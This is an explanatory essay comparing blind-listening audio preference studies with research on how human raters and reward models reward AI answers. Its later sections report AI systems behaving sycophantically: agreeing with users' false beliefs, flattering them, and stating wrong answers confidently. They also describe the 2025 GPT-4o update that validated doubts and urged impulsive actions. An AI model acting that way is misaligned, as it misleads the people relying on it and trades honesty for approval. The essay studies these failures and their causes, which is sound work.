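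Distortion in the records can't be the whole explanation, because the 29-piece orchestra was playing live in another studio, connected by wire. That leaves the microphones, the electronics and the loudspeaker. Chinn and Eisenberg found very little distortion in the electronics, but they couldn't measure the loudspeaker's and relied on trained observers, who heard none. LeBel also suspected the studios, where he thought engineers arranged the room and microphones to strengthen the upper midrange so that voices would sound natural on a $19.95 radio. On a wide-range system, the same broadcast could sound much too bright. If so, the listeners' choice corrected an error made earlier in the chain and brought the sound closer to what the orchestra had played.

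### What people are used to

LeBel dismissed familiarity too soon. Olson had found that 75 percent of listeners in their thirties preferred the full range for popular music, compared with 59 percent of those aged 14 to 20, and suggested that this was because the younger listeners were used to radios and juke boxes. In Chinn and Eisenberg's study, FM owners chose the wide range for classical music almost twice as often as ordinary radio listeners did. Experience with FM may have changed their taste, or people who already liked treble may have been more likely to buy an FM set.

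Chinn and Eisenberg doubted that familiarity explained listeners' preferences. They argued that people hear the full range of the human voice in every conversation, yet the listeners in their tests didn't prefer it for recorded speech.

The psychologist Roger Kirk settled part of this argument with an experiment at Ohio State University, reported in IRE Transactions on Audio (1956). He thought people learn separate expectations for each source, so they expect a voice from a loudspeaker to sound different from a voice across the table. If so, hearing a different loudspeaker sound for a few weeks should change what they like.

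Kirk first tested 210 students with four frequency ranges, the narrowest from 180 to 3,000 hertz and the widest from 30 to 15,000. The students compared every pair of ranges on five records, making 30 choices each, and generally preferred the restricted ranges. One group then attended thirteen sessions of recorded music over six and a half weeks, always with the widest range, and another attended the same number of sessions with the narrowest. Each group had a control group with matching initial scores that attended no sessions.

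When Kirk repeated the test, the preferences of both groups had moved significantly towards the range they had been hearing. The sessions averaged 40 minutes, so the change took less than nine hours of listening. The shift was largest for the kinds of music Kirk had played most often, as he would expect if the students had learned how that music ought to sound.

Distortion can't explain this shift, because the equipment was the same before and after, but it could explain why the students initially preferred restricted ranges. The students may also have guessed what Kirk was hoping for, since thirteen sessions of conspicuously dull or bright music were a strong hint.

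Kirk then gave one group a short lecture on high fidelity, with demonstrations, and asked them to pick the more faithful version instead of the more pleasant one. They were right 89 percent of the time for four of the records and 71 percent for the fifth, a symphony. So students from a population that tended to prefer restricted sound could usually identify the more accurate version once they had learned what to listen for and were asked to judge accuracy. Preference tests and fidelity tests can therefore give different results even when the difference is easy to hear.

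Half a century later, Jonathan Berger, a music professor at Stanford University, made a similar claim about MP3 files, saying that "abnormality can become a feature." An MP3 encoder shrinks a recording by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to notice. At 128 kilobits per second, a common setting at the time, an MP3 has about one-eleventh as much data as the CD version, and listeners can sometimes hear swirling or metallic faults. Over about seven years of informal tests, Berger found that new students increasingly preferred the MP3 version.

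Many newspapers repeated the claim, but Berger hadn't published the study. Olive wrote to him for details, got no reply, and ran his own test in 2010, guessing at the settings Berger had used. Eighteen high-school students visiting Harman heard three pieces of music and some applause in both formats, without knowing which was which. Each made 12 choices, and together they preferred the CD in 145 of 216 trials, or 67 percent, which would almost never happen by chance.

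Seven of the 18 students chose the CD at least nine times out of 12, so the result didn't depend on one or two sharp-eared listeners. Olive treated nine as the threshold for a significant individual preference. That is slightly generous, since a student who was guessing would reach it 7 percent of the time, but only one or two of 18 guessers would be expected to do so. Only one student chose the MP3 more often than the CD, by seven to five, which could easily be chance.

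Gizmodo's *Teens may not be as tin eared as we previously thought* noted the small number of students and pointed out that Harman, which sells loudspeakers, has an interest in finding that young people care about sound quality. Olive later tested 58 high-school and college students, who preferred the CD in 70 percent of trials. He had chosen excerpts that would make the faults audible, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary listening.

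Olive's results don't contradict Kirk's. Teenagers in 2010 had probably heard many MP3s, but they had also heard CDs, and nobody had restricted them to one format for six weeks. Olive's results are evidence against the idea that a generation had come to like the faults in MP3s. Berger may have observed a real trend among his own students, but without his data we can't rule out differences in loudness, the choice of music or how he asked the question.

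### Loudspeakers judged blind

Loudspeakers differ much more than amplifiers do, so listeners can easily hear the differences, and experimenters can go straight to asking which loudspeaker they prefer. An accurate loudspeaker plays all frequencies at the same strength for someone sitting in front of it. The sound it sends to the sides should also change smoothly with frequency, because much of that sound reaches the listener after bouncing off the walls.

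Olive gave the 18 students a second test, with four loudspeakers costing from $500 to $3,800 a pair. A loudspeaker's position changes its sound, so a machine moved each one into the same place before it played. Olive also matched their levels to within 0.1 decibels. Thirteen students gave their highest average rating to the loudspeaker with the flattest response, which was also the cheapest. If they had been guessing, only four or five would have done so.

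Harman made the winning loudspeaker and chose its competitors. Blinding prevents listeners from favouring a brand, but a company can still choose rivals that are likely to lose. One competitor had raised bass and treble, which Olive described as a "boom and tizz" character chosen by the marketing department. If he was right about the motive, another manufacturer expected customers to like an inaccuracy, but listeners in this test preferred Harman's loudspeaker.

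In a larger study in 2012, Olive tested the 58 American students, 149 Japanese college students and 12 trained listeners employed by Harman, and on average every group again liked the most accurate loudspeaker best. The trained listeners differed mainly in being stricter and more consistent. In the 2010 test they had rated each loudspeaker about 1.5 points lower than the students on an 11-point scale, a pattern Olive had also reported in *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003). Training seems to make people better at expressing a preference they already have.

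In Chinn and Eisenberg's study, musicians disliked wide-range classical music more than other listeners did. Kirk found that students with at least eight years of music lessons preferred restricted sound more often than those with less than one year. He suggested that musicians listen to more recordings and so become more used to the limitations of recorded sound. Another possibility is that musicians attend to the playing and have to be taught to listen to the equipment.

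Averages can hide individual tastes. Five of Olive's 18 students preferred one of the less accurate loudspeakers, and some of them may have liked its colouration. But experimenters can mistake a difference between seats for a difference between people. In *Hearing is Believing vs. Believing is Hearing*, Toole and Olive (1994) found that one loudspeaker's average rating varied by 2.3 points out of 10 depending on where listeners sat. The experimenters had told listeners that a gap of more than 2 points meant a strong preference. This loudspeaker sent uneven sound to the sides, so people in different seats heard different things. Two other loudspeakers in the study measured well but had different amounts of treble, and listeners divided between them. That looks more like a difference in taste, though only about small departures from neutral.

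A reader of Olive's article objected that listeners might simply prefer loudspeakers that resemble the ones used to make the recording. Olive agreed that nobody knew which loudspeakers those were, but said that the most popular studio models aim for the same flat response. This probably helps to explain why listeners prefer accurate loudspeakers. A recording engineer adjusts the music until it sounds good on a fairly neutral loudspeaker, and another neutral loudspeaker reproduces those adjustments. The accurate version is therefore one that somebody has already made pleasing, whereas nobody has done this for a correct but unwelcome answer to a medical question.

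### When listeners know what they are hearing

Toole and Olive had set out to measure how much it matters whether listeners can see the loudspeakers. Forty Harman employees listened to four models. Two were large, expensive Harman loudspeakers, and the third was a prestigious competitor's model at a similar price. The fourth was a small, cheap plastic system, also from Harman, included as an "honesty" check because it sounded much better than it looked. In the blind version, a cloth screen hid all four. In the sighted version, they removed the screen and told listeners the brand, model and price.

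Blind listeners rated the small system about as highly as the competitor. Sighted listeners rated it lower, and many admitted that before the music started, they had expected it to sound inferior. Company loyalty can't explain this, since the small system was a Harman product and the competitor wasn't.

Seeing the loudspeakers also made people less responsive to the sound. When Toole and Olive moved the loudspeakers, the blind ratings changed a great deal. Listeners had no clear favourite in one arrangement and strong preferences in the other. The sighted ratings hardly changed, although the sound had changed just as much.

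Different people had taken part in the blind and sighted versions, so Toole and Olive repeated the comparison with four experienced listeners who did both, in the same seats. Their blind ratings were close, but when they could see the loudspeakers, they rated the two big ones moderately higher, the competitor slightly higher and the small system slightly lower. Their experience did not prevent this shift. All four did the blind version first, so practice could have affected the sighted ratings, but there is no obvious reason why it would favour the large, expensive models.

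Much of tube amplifiers' reputation comes from sighted listening. Toole and Olive's results suggest that seeing an amplifier could be enough to raise its ratings noticeably, even if its distortion were inaudible.

A label can have a similar effect. At the end of their sessions, Chinn and Eisenberg explained the terms "low fidelity" and "high fidelity", told the listeners which light stood for which, and played another passage. Before they knew which was which, 59 percent of the FM owners preferred the narrow range for classical music and 28 percent preferred the wide. Afterward, 31 percent preferred the narrow range and 55 percent the wide. Chinn and Eisenberg attributed the reversal to the prestige of the words, which FM publicity had used heavily. The explanation may also have taught some listeners what to listen for, as Kirk's lecture did. After the same explanation, 80 percent of the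 professional musicians still chose low fidelity.

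## What people reward when they rate AI answers

Suppose raters choose between a short, correct warning not to drink alcohol with a medicine and a friendly, detailed assurance that a glass or two will do no harm. A rater who picks the assurance may have missed the error, or may have noticed it but cared more about something else, such as the amount of detail. The instructions may also have asked only for the better answer, without mentioning accuracy, and the rater may have taken "better" to mean nicer to read.

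A rater who picks an answer containing an error may or may not have noticed it. The vote looks the same either way, but only a rater who noticed the error is knowingly giving up accuracy for something else. A rater who missed it may care a great deal about accuracy and believe they are rewarding it.

### How many errors raters have to catch

A small model makes it easier to see how noticing errors and liking pleasant answers combine. Suppose that a wrong answer is more pleasing than the accurate one it competes with. A rater notices the error with probability d and then always picks the accurate answer. Otherwise, the rater picks the more pleasing answer with probability q. The wrong answer therefore wins with probability:

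(1 − d) × q

The wrong answer wins more than half of the comparisons when d is less than 1 − 1/(2q). If q is 0.7, this happens when raters catch fewer than about 29 percent of errors, and if q is 0.6, when they catch fewer than about 17 percent. If q is 0.5, raters have no preference for the pleasing answer, and the wrong one can't win more than half of the comparisons even if nobody notices an error.

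A wrong answer can lose most comparisons and still get many votes. If q is 0.7 and raters catch half of the errors, it wins 35 percent of the time.

The model assumes that everyone who notices an error votes against it. To drop that assumption, let c be the probability that a rater who notices the error picks the wrong answer anyway. The wrong answer then wins with probability:

d × c + (1 − d) × q

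With q at 0.7 and c at 0.3, raters have to catch half the errors, instead of 29 percent, to stop the wrong answer from winning most comparisons. Not asking raters about accuracy could affect both d and c. Raters who aren't looking for errors will probably catch fewer, and those who notice one may think it doesn't count.

### Truth against agreement

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a set that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to assess which answer in each pair had more of each of 23 qualities, including politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each quality raised an answer's chance of being preferred when the other qualities were equal.

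No single quality changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50 to 56 percent. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also helped, but GPT-4 labeled which answers were truthful, so any falsehood it failed to detect counted as true.

If one pleasing quality makes q at most 0.56, a wrong answer with that advantage wins most comparisons only when raters catch fewer than about 11 percent of errors. An answer can please in several ways at once, however. Sharma and colleagues used this formula:

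probability of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Here s is the sum of the effects of every quality in which the answer is ahead, minus the effects of those in which it is behind. A single effect of 0.24 gives 56 percent, and three effects of that size (0.72 in total) give 67 percent. So q could reach 0.7, but only for an answer that is ahead in three or four of the qualities that raters like most.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether raters prefer truthful answers to agreeable ones. They collected 266 misconceptions, from easy ones (sound can travel through a vacuum) to hard ones (it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker). For each, a language model wrote one paragraph that corrected a user who believed the misconception and another that convincingly agreed. To make the agreeing paragraph as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored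 highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, making 1,330 comparisons in all.

The crowdworkers usually preferred the truth, though less reliably when the misconception was harder. (The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that Anthropic's model Claude 2 gave of the misconception being true.)

The crowdworkers chose the truthful answer most of the time, even though the test favoured the false ones. Sharma and colleagues told them not to look anything up and asked only which answer was better, without mentioning accuracy. When the crowdworkers chose false answers, it was probably mainly because they failed to notice the errors, which would explain why they did worse on the harder misconceptions.

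On the other hand, the crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception, so a false answer had to persuade them without flattering them. A user who has believed for years that sugar makes children hyperactive may like a correction less than they did. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledged that some of the 266 statements might be true, in which case the crowdworkers judged more accurately than it appears.

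### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) provide rough values for d in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had AI models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of those answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

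| Wording | Answers in which crowdworkers reported factual errors | Answers in which the researchers found them | First figure divided by second (rough d) | Wrong answer's chance of winning if q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 30% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 55% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 64% |

The crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, but the actual order was the reverse. The cautious answers may have had the fewest errors because they tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims.

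The last two columns are only a rough guide. Some of the errors that crowdworkers reported may not have been real, which would make d lower. The figures also combine several workers' marks, usually by taking the most common one, so a minority who did notice an error can be missed. The 300 checked answers were spread over five kinds of wording, and refusals were left out, so each of the researchers' percentages is probably based on only 6 to 14 faulty answers. The difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent could easily be chance, but the gap between what the researchers found and what the crowdworkers reported is too large to be.

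Hosking and colleagues asked the crowdworkers specifically about factual errors and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so poor instructions can't explain this gap.

The crowdworkers also let their general impression of an answer affect their judgement of its facts. As a check on attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them answers to a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge the facts separately.

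In an earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues, one group of workers marked the errors in 900 answers, and another group scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. People may not care much about errors, or the scorers may not have noticed errors that the other group found, whereas a refusal is easy to notice.

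People who looked for errors before scoring gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely. Hosking and colleagues took this as a sign that asking about errors changes what people reward. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because the same person supplied both the error marks and the score. The two would have agreed more closely even if asking about errors had changed nothing.

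Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether sounding confident made answers seem better or being good made them seem more confident. The cautious answers scored worst, but the instruction to be cautious had also raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent, so raters may have been marking down refusals more than caution.

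### What people say they value

Raters who don't care about accuracy might say so when asked. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI with how they rated 29,347 answers. The data came from PRISM, a public collection of ratings from late 2023. Participants first scored how important various attributes were to them, from 0 to 100. They then held several conversations in which up to four AI models answered the same opening message, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

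On average, participants rated the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 88.7, almost as high as helpfulness at 89.6. But length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, had the strongest link of any feature to how they rated answers. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation (a typical difference between answers to the same message) scored 5.56 points higher. A similar difference in relevance to the message was linked to 3.69 more points, and in the use of lists and headings to 1.93 more. Refusals and disclaimers were linked to 2.14 fewer points. For comparison, a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation were typically 52 points apart.

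Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual. This resembles the mistake listeners make when they hear a slightly louder amplifier as clearer, but Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct. The median answer had only 57 words, and at that length an extra sentence often adds something useful, so participants may have been right to think the longer answers more informative.

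Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who put more weight on an attribute rewarded it more when rating answers. The researchers used a measurable feature of the text to stand for each attribute, but some of these features were poor substitutes. For factual content, for example, they counted numbers and capitalized words. Stated priorities initially appeared to make almost no difference, changing how much people rewarded these features by just 0.08 points on average.

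When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of each AI model, the average rose to 0.93 points. People who cared more about factual answers than about other things gave somewhat higher ratings to models that other people considered factual. The effect is still small on a 100-point scale, but it suggests that these participants were trying to reward accuracy and had to rely on what looked accurate.

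Some participants did have a settled preference about length. About 24 percent asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, and 7 percent asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, so they, at least, noticed length and had an opinion about it.

People also preferred longer answers in more recent data. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a website where people put their own questions to two unnamed AI systems that could search the web. The effect of length was 0.334 on the study's standardized scale. In the formula that Sharma and colleagues used, this gives the longer of two otherwise equal answers a 58 percent chance of winning. When users only wanted to look up a fact, the effect was less than half as large, and the chance fell to 54 percent.

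### Advice that takes the user's side

Long or confident answers can be accurate, but sycophantic advice may please people because it is inaccurate. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people rate such advice in three experiments with 2,405 US participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Each participant read one reply, which either sided with the person asking or agreed with the forum users. In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds.

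Participants rated the sycophantic advice higher in quality in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or about 9 to 15 percent. They also trusted its source more and were more willing to return for more advice.

Few participants seem to have thought of the sycophantic AI's answers as flattery, and they often described it as objective, fair or honest. After the live conversations, participants rated how right they had been in the conflict on a seven-point scale. Those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher than those who had talked to the other model. Someone who has just become more convinced that they were right has less reason to give the advice a low rating.

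One of the experiments, with 804 participants, also tested tone by showing some people replies in a warm, human-like style and others replies in a neutral, machine-like style. The style had no significant effect on how highly they rated the advice. Participants in this experiment rewarded agreement but not friendliness, so raters who prefer a sycophantic answer aren't necessarily responding to its pleasant manner.

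These results don't directly give a value for q, because each participant saw only one kind of advice and never chose between two. The experiments also had no neutral advice. In the live conversations, the alternative to a sycophantic model was a harsh one. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reported that the researchers had instructed this harsh model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

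The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of these users had probably behaved reasonably, and for them the agreeable advice was more accurate. The live experiment therefore shows that people prefer agreement to blame, but not that they prefer inaccurate advice to accurate advice. The Reddit disputes are stronger evidence because other people had judged them independently, although a forum's judgment of someone's behaviour is less certain than the fact that a medicine reacts with alcohol.

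### Citations, experts and ordinary users

Many raters seem to treat citations as decoration, though citations should help them notice errors by showing where to check claims. Miroyan and colleagues found that users preferred answers with more citations, with an effect of 0.209, equivalent to a 55 percent chance of winning.

For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had an effect of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so either kind gave an answer about a 57 percent chance of winning. Users apparently either didn't open the links or didn't mind that the pages were irrelevant. But the analysis is correlational, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to users for other reasons.

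Experts were harder to impress by citations alone. *SciArena* (2025) collected 20,832 votes from 102 researchers on AI answers to questions about scientific literature. The researchers had all published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The number of citations hardly mattered to them (an effect of 0.039, or a 51 percent chance of winning). Supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), while irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it by about the same amount (−0.154).

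Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) later analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separating the number of citations from the variety of sources. An answer that was one standard deviation ahead in variety was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, but an answer equally far ahead in the number of citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. The experts may have found repeated citations of the same papers distracting. Length had no significant effect.

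Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern in 169 comparisons from another project, whose annotators had PhD-level training. Those annotators also marked down answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, a fault a careful reader can spot without knowing the subject.

Expertise probably protects raters from superficial qualities to some extent, but the experts and the ordinary users were judging different things. The SciArena questions were all about research, and its organizers had removed bold type, bullet points and other formatting from the answers. There is also contrary evidence from one case. In a literature-review task described in *OmniScientist* (2025), the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect" on the votes.

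A fair comparison would have experts and users judge the same answers. Miroyan and colleagues did this on a small scale, asking three experts to judge 100 of the pairs that users had voted on. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The users may still have been right when the experts disagreed with them, because only the users knew what they had wanted from their questions.

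When the SciArena researchers judged the same pairs again after two weeks or more, they gave the same verdict 94 percent of the time, and a second expert agreed with the first on 82 percent of pairs. Moir's listeners, by contrast, expressed preferences almost as often when they heard the same amplifier twice as when they heard two different ones. The SciArena experts were clearly responding to real differences between the answers, but their consistency can't show that they were rewarding accuracy, since two experts can both like a well-organized paragraph.

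### Hearing a difference and checking a fact

A listener switching back and forth between two amplifiers can notice an audible difference within seconds. A wrong drug dose in an AI answer looks just like a right one, so a rater has to know the subject or look it up to find the error, and paid raters rarely have long to do that. Hosking and colleagues paid workers 60 pence to check two answers for several kinds of error, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so the typical pair took less than three minutes.

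This limits how much asking raters about accuracy can help. Roger Kirk's students could usually pick the more faithful recording after one short lecture, because the same lesson applied to every record. The crowdworkers who looked for factual errors in ordinary AI answers found perhaps a fifth of them, and no short lecture could have prepared them for every fact they might need to check.

Raters can check accuracy more easily than listeners can. A listener with two amplifiers but no measuring equipment can't easily establish which is more accurate. A rater with enough time can usually find a reliable source. The leaflet in the medicine packet, for example, gives the correct answer to the question about alcohol, whichever answer the rater prefers.

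Raters can reward a wrong answer without liking its errors. They may prefer it because it is longer, more confident or full of citations, and not notice the errors. Similarly, listeners can choose a less accurate amplifier because it is slightly louder, but distortion they can't hear gives a tube amplifier no advantage in a blind test. Sycophantic advice is closer to the popular explanation of tube sound, because people are attracted to the inaccuracy itself, whether or not they recognize it as inaccurate.

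## How training on ratings turns a preference into behaviour

Most of the preferences that researchers have measured in raters are small. For example, an answer could gain about 6 percentage points by agreeing with the user. These preferences matter because RLHF, unlike amplifier tests, uses an optimiser, a procedure that keeps adjusting the assistant to raise its score. Even the record makers who competed for loudness had to guess what would sell. RLHF makes the adjustments automatically, so a slight preference in the ratings can become something the assistant does almost every time.

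### From votes to rewards

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores, r, to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry rule:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

This is the formula that Sharma and colleagues used, with the gap between two rewards in place of s, and exp(x) meaning e raised to the power x. Turned round, the rule gives the gap that fits a known split of votes:

rA − rB = ln(P/(1 − P))

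Suppose raters choose an agreeable but wrong answer over a correction 55 percent of the time. The gap between the two answers' reward scores is then ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The gap would be the same whether every rater slightly favoured the agreeable answer or nine in ten missed the error and guessed while the tenth always chose the agreeable answer, because the reward model learns only the overall percentage.

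### From rewards to behaviour

Developers don't usually train an assistant to raise its reward at any cost, because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people rated. They add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training worked perfectly, the probability of each answer would end up as:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

The number β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near its starting point. A small β holds it loosely. For two kinds of answer, the formula becomes:

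new odds = original odds × exp(reward gap/β)

Suppose the starting model gives the agreeable answer half the time. With β at 1, it would give that answer 55 percent of the time after training, matching the raters' votes. With β at 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds (55 to 45) to the tenth power, or 7.4 to 1, so the model gives the agreeable answer 88 percent of the time. With β at 0.05, the figure is 98 percent, so the model hardly ever corrects anyone even though the raters were almost evenly divided.

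Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the assistant write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With four answers and an even starting split, the agreeable kind wins unless all four happen to be corrections:

1 − (1/2)⁴ = 94 percent

If the reward model has no noise, this figure is the same however small the gap is.

| Raters' preference | Agreeable answers before | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 | Best of four |
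|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 94% |
| 51 to 49 | 50% | 60% | 69% | 94% |
| 55 to 45 | 1% | 7% | 36% | 4% |

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on the starting model. If that model almost always corrects the user, the optimiser has few agreeable answers to select from, though these can still become more common if β is small enough.

The example exaggerates what happens in practice, especially for the best of four. Real answers differ in other ways that affect their scores, such as length and clarity. If these differences give the scores of each kind of answer a standard deviation of 1, then with a gap of 0.20 the best of four is the agreeable kind only about 55 percent of the time. Real training also follows the ideal formula only approximately.

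### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when answers of each kind have many different scores. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The formula above multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and then divides by the average of exp(r/β), so that the probabilities still add up to 1. It follows that:

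change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) ÷ average of exp(r/β)

As before, β is the reciprocal of the paper's β. Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers, and it is positive if the agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(r/β) than the others. Training makes the model more sycophantic on a prompt if the covariance is positive and less so if it is negative.

When training is gentle, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Stronger training doesn't always increase sycophancy, because the few highest-scoring answers then matter most. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually well explained, scores 3. The average correction scores only 0.3. Starting from an even split, gentle training with β at 2 raises agreement to 55 percent, but stronger training with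 β at 0.5 cuts agreement to 15 percent, because the model has learned to write the well-explained correction.

The average reward gap can favour correction even when most votes favour agreement, because a few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can outweigh many narrow majorities for agreement. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gap is the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over all pairs of an agreeing answer and a correction, where P is the agreeing answer's share of the votes. If agreement wins 60 percent of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 percent in the tenth, it wins 54 percent overall, yet the average gap is about −0.09, in favour of correction.

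Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, since that person may share any misconception in the prompt. They didn't test this.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. On the rest, they scored the accurate answers higher, so training should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

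A second test supported this. The researchers split the prompts by whether the reward model had scored the sycophantic answer higher. They then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the sycophantic answer had scored higher and fell on the others. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winners, so this result was likely, but it wasn't guaranteed, since the new answers came from a different model. The researchers also compared one publicly available model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards.

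The figure of 30 to 40 percent is uncertain because the instruction to support the user probably changed the answers' tone as well as their content. As the paper acknowledges, the reward models may therefore have been scoring encouragement rather than agreement. The largest of the three reward models also had only about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and companies often use much larger ones.

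The paper proposes subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among corrections. In the 55-to-45 example, λ is 0.20, which cancels the gap, so the model agrees half the time, as it did before training. The researchers proved that, among all trained models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

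But the penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model already had. To apply it, developers need to detect when the user is wrong and the answer agrees with them, and training may teach the assistant to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty without testing it, but they cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when picking the best of several answers.

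### Reward models that disagree with people

The formulas treat the reward as an accurate record of what raters prefer, but reward models also pick up preferences that people don't share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time, making them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority judgement with the choices of AI models.

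The reward models' choices differed from the majority's on 39.4 percent of the pairs overall, and on more than half of those testing jargon and vagueness. On average across the five features, people slightly disliked having more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favoured it (+0.36).

In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons from the training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one of the two contained any. They may have chosen many of those answers for other reasons, such as the knowledge they showed, since people and models that know a subject well tend to use its technical terms. A reward model can't easily separate the jargon from those other reasons, and may learn to reward the jargon itself.

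Reward models did not exaggerate the taste for flattery, however. Like people, they chose the flattering version about half the time. The general-purpose language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement with users than that result suggests. It tested five reward models, each only on questions where the model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. The two studies measured different things, since a flattering answer can be correct.

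All five reward models also penalized hedging. They usually gave a higher score to a plainly stated wrong answer than to the same answer beginning with "I'm not entirely sure". When the researchers added that phrase to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to sound sure when it isn't. Human raters may be partly responsible, since Hosking and colleagues found that they overlooked errors in assertive answers.

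The results for length are harder to attribute to raters. Fein and colleagues had the reward models choose between right and wrong answers to school maths problems, after making some of the right answers much longer without changing the result. The oldest reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones more often chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. An assistant that learned this bias would be terse because of that correction, not because people like short answers.

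### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which user feedback probably helped make ChatGPT sycophantic. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

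In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer, and had also changed its use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

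Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. In such tests, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the new model. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model's behaviour also generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

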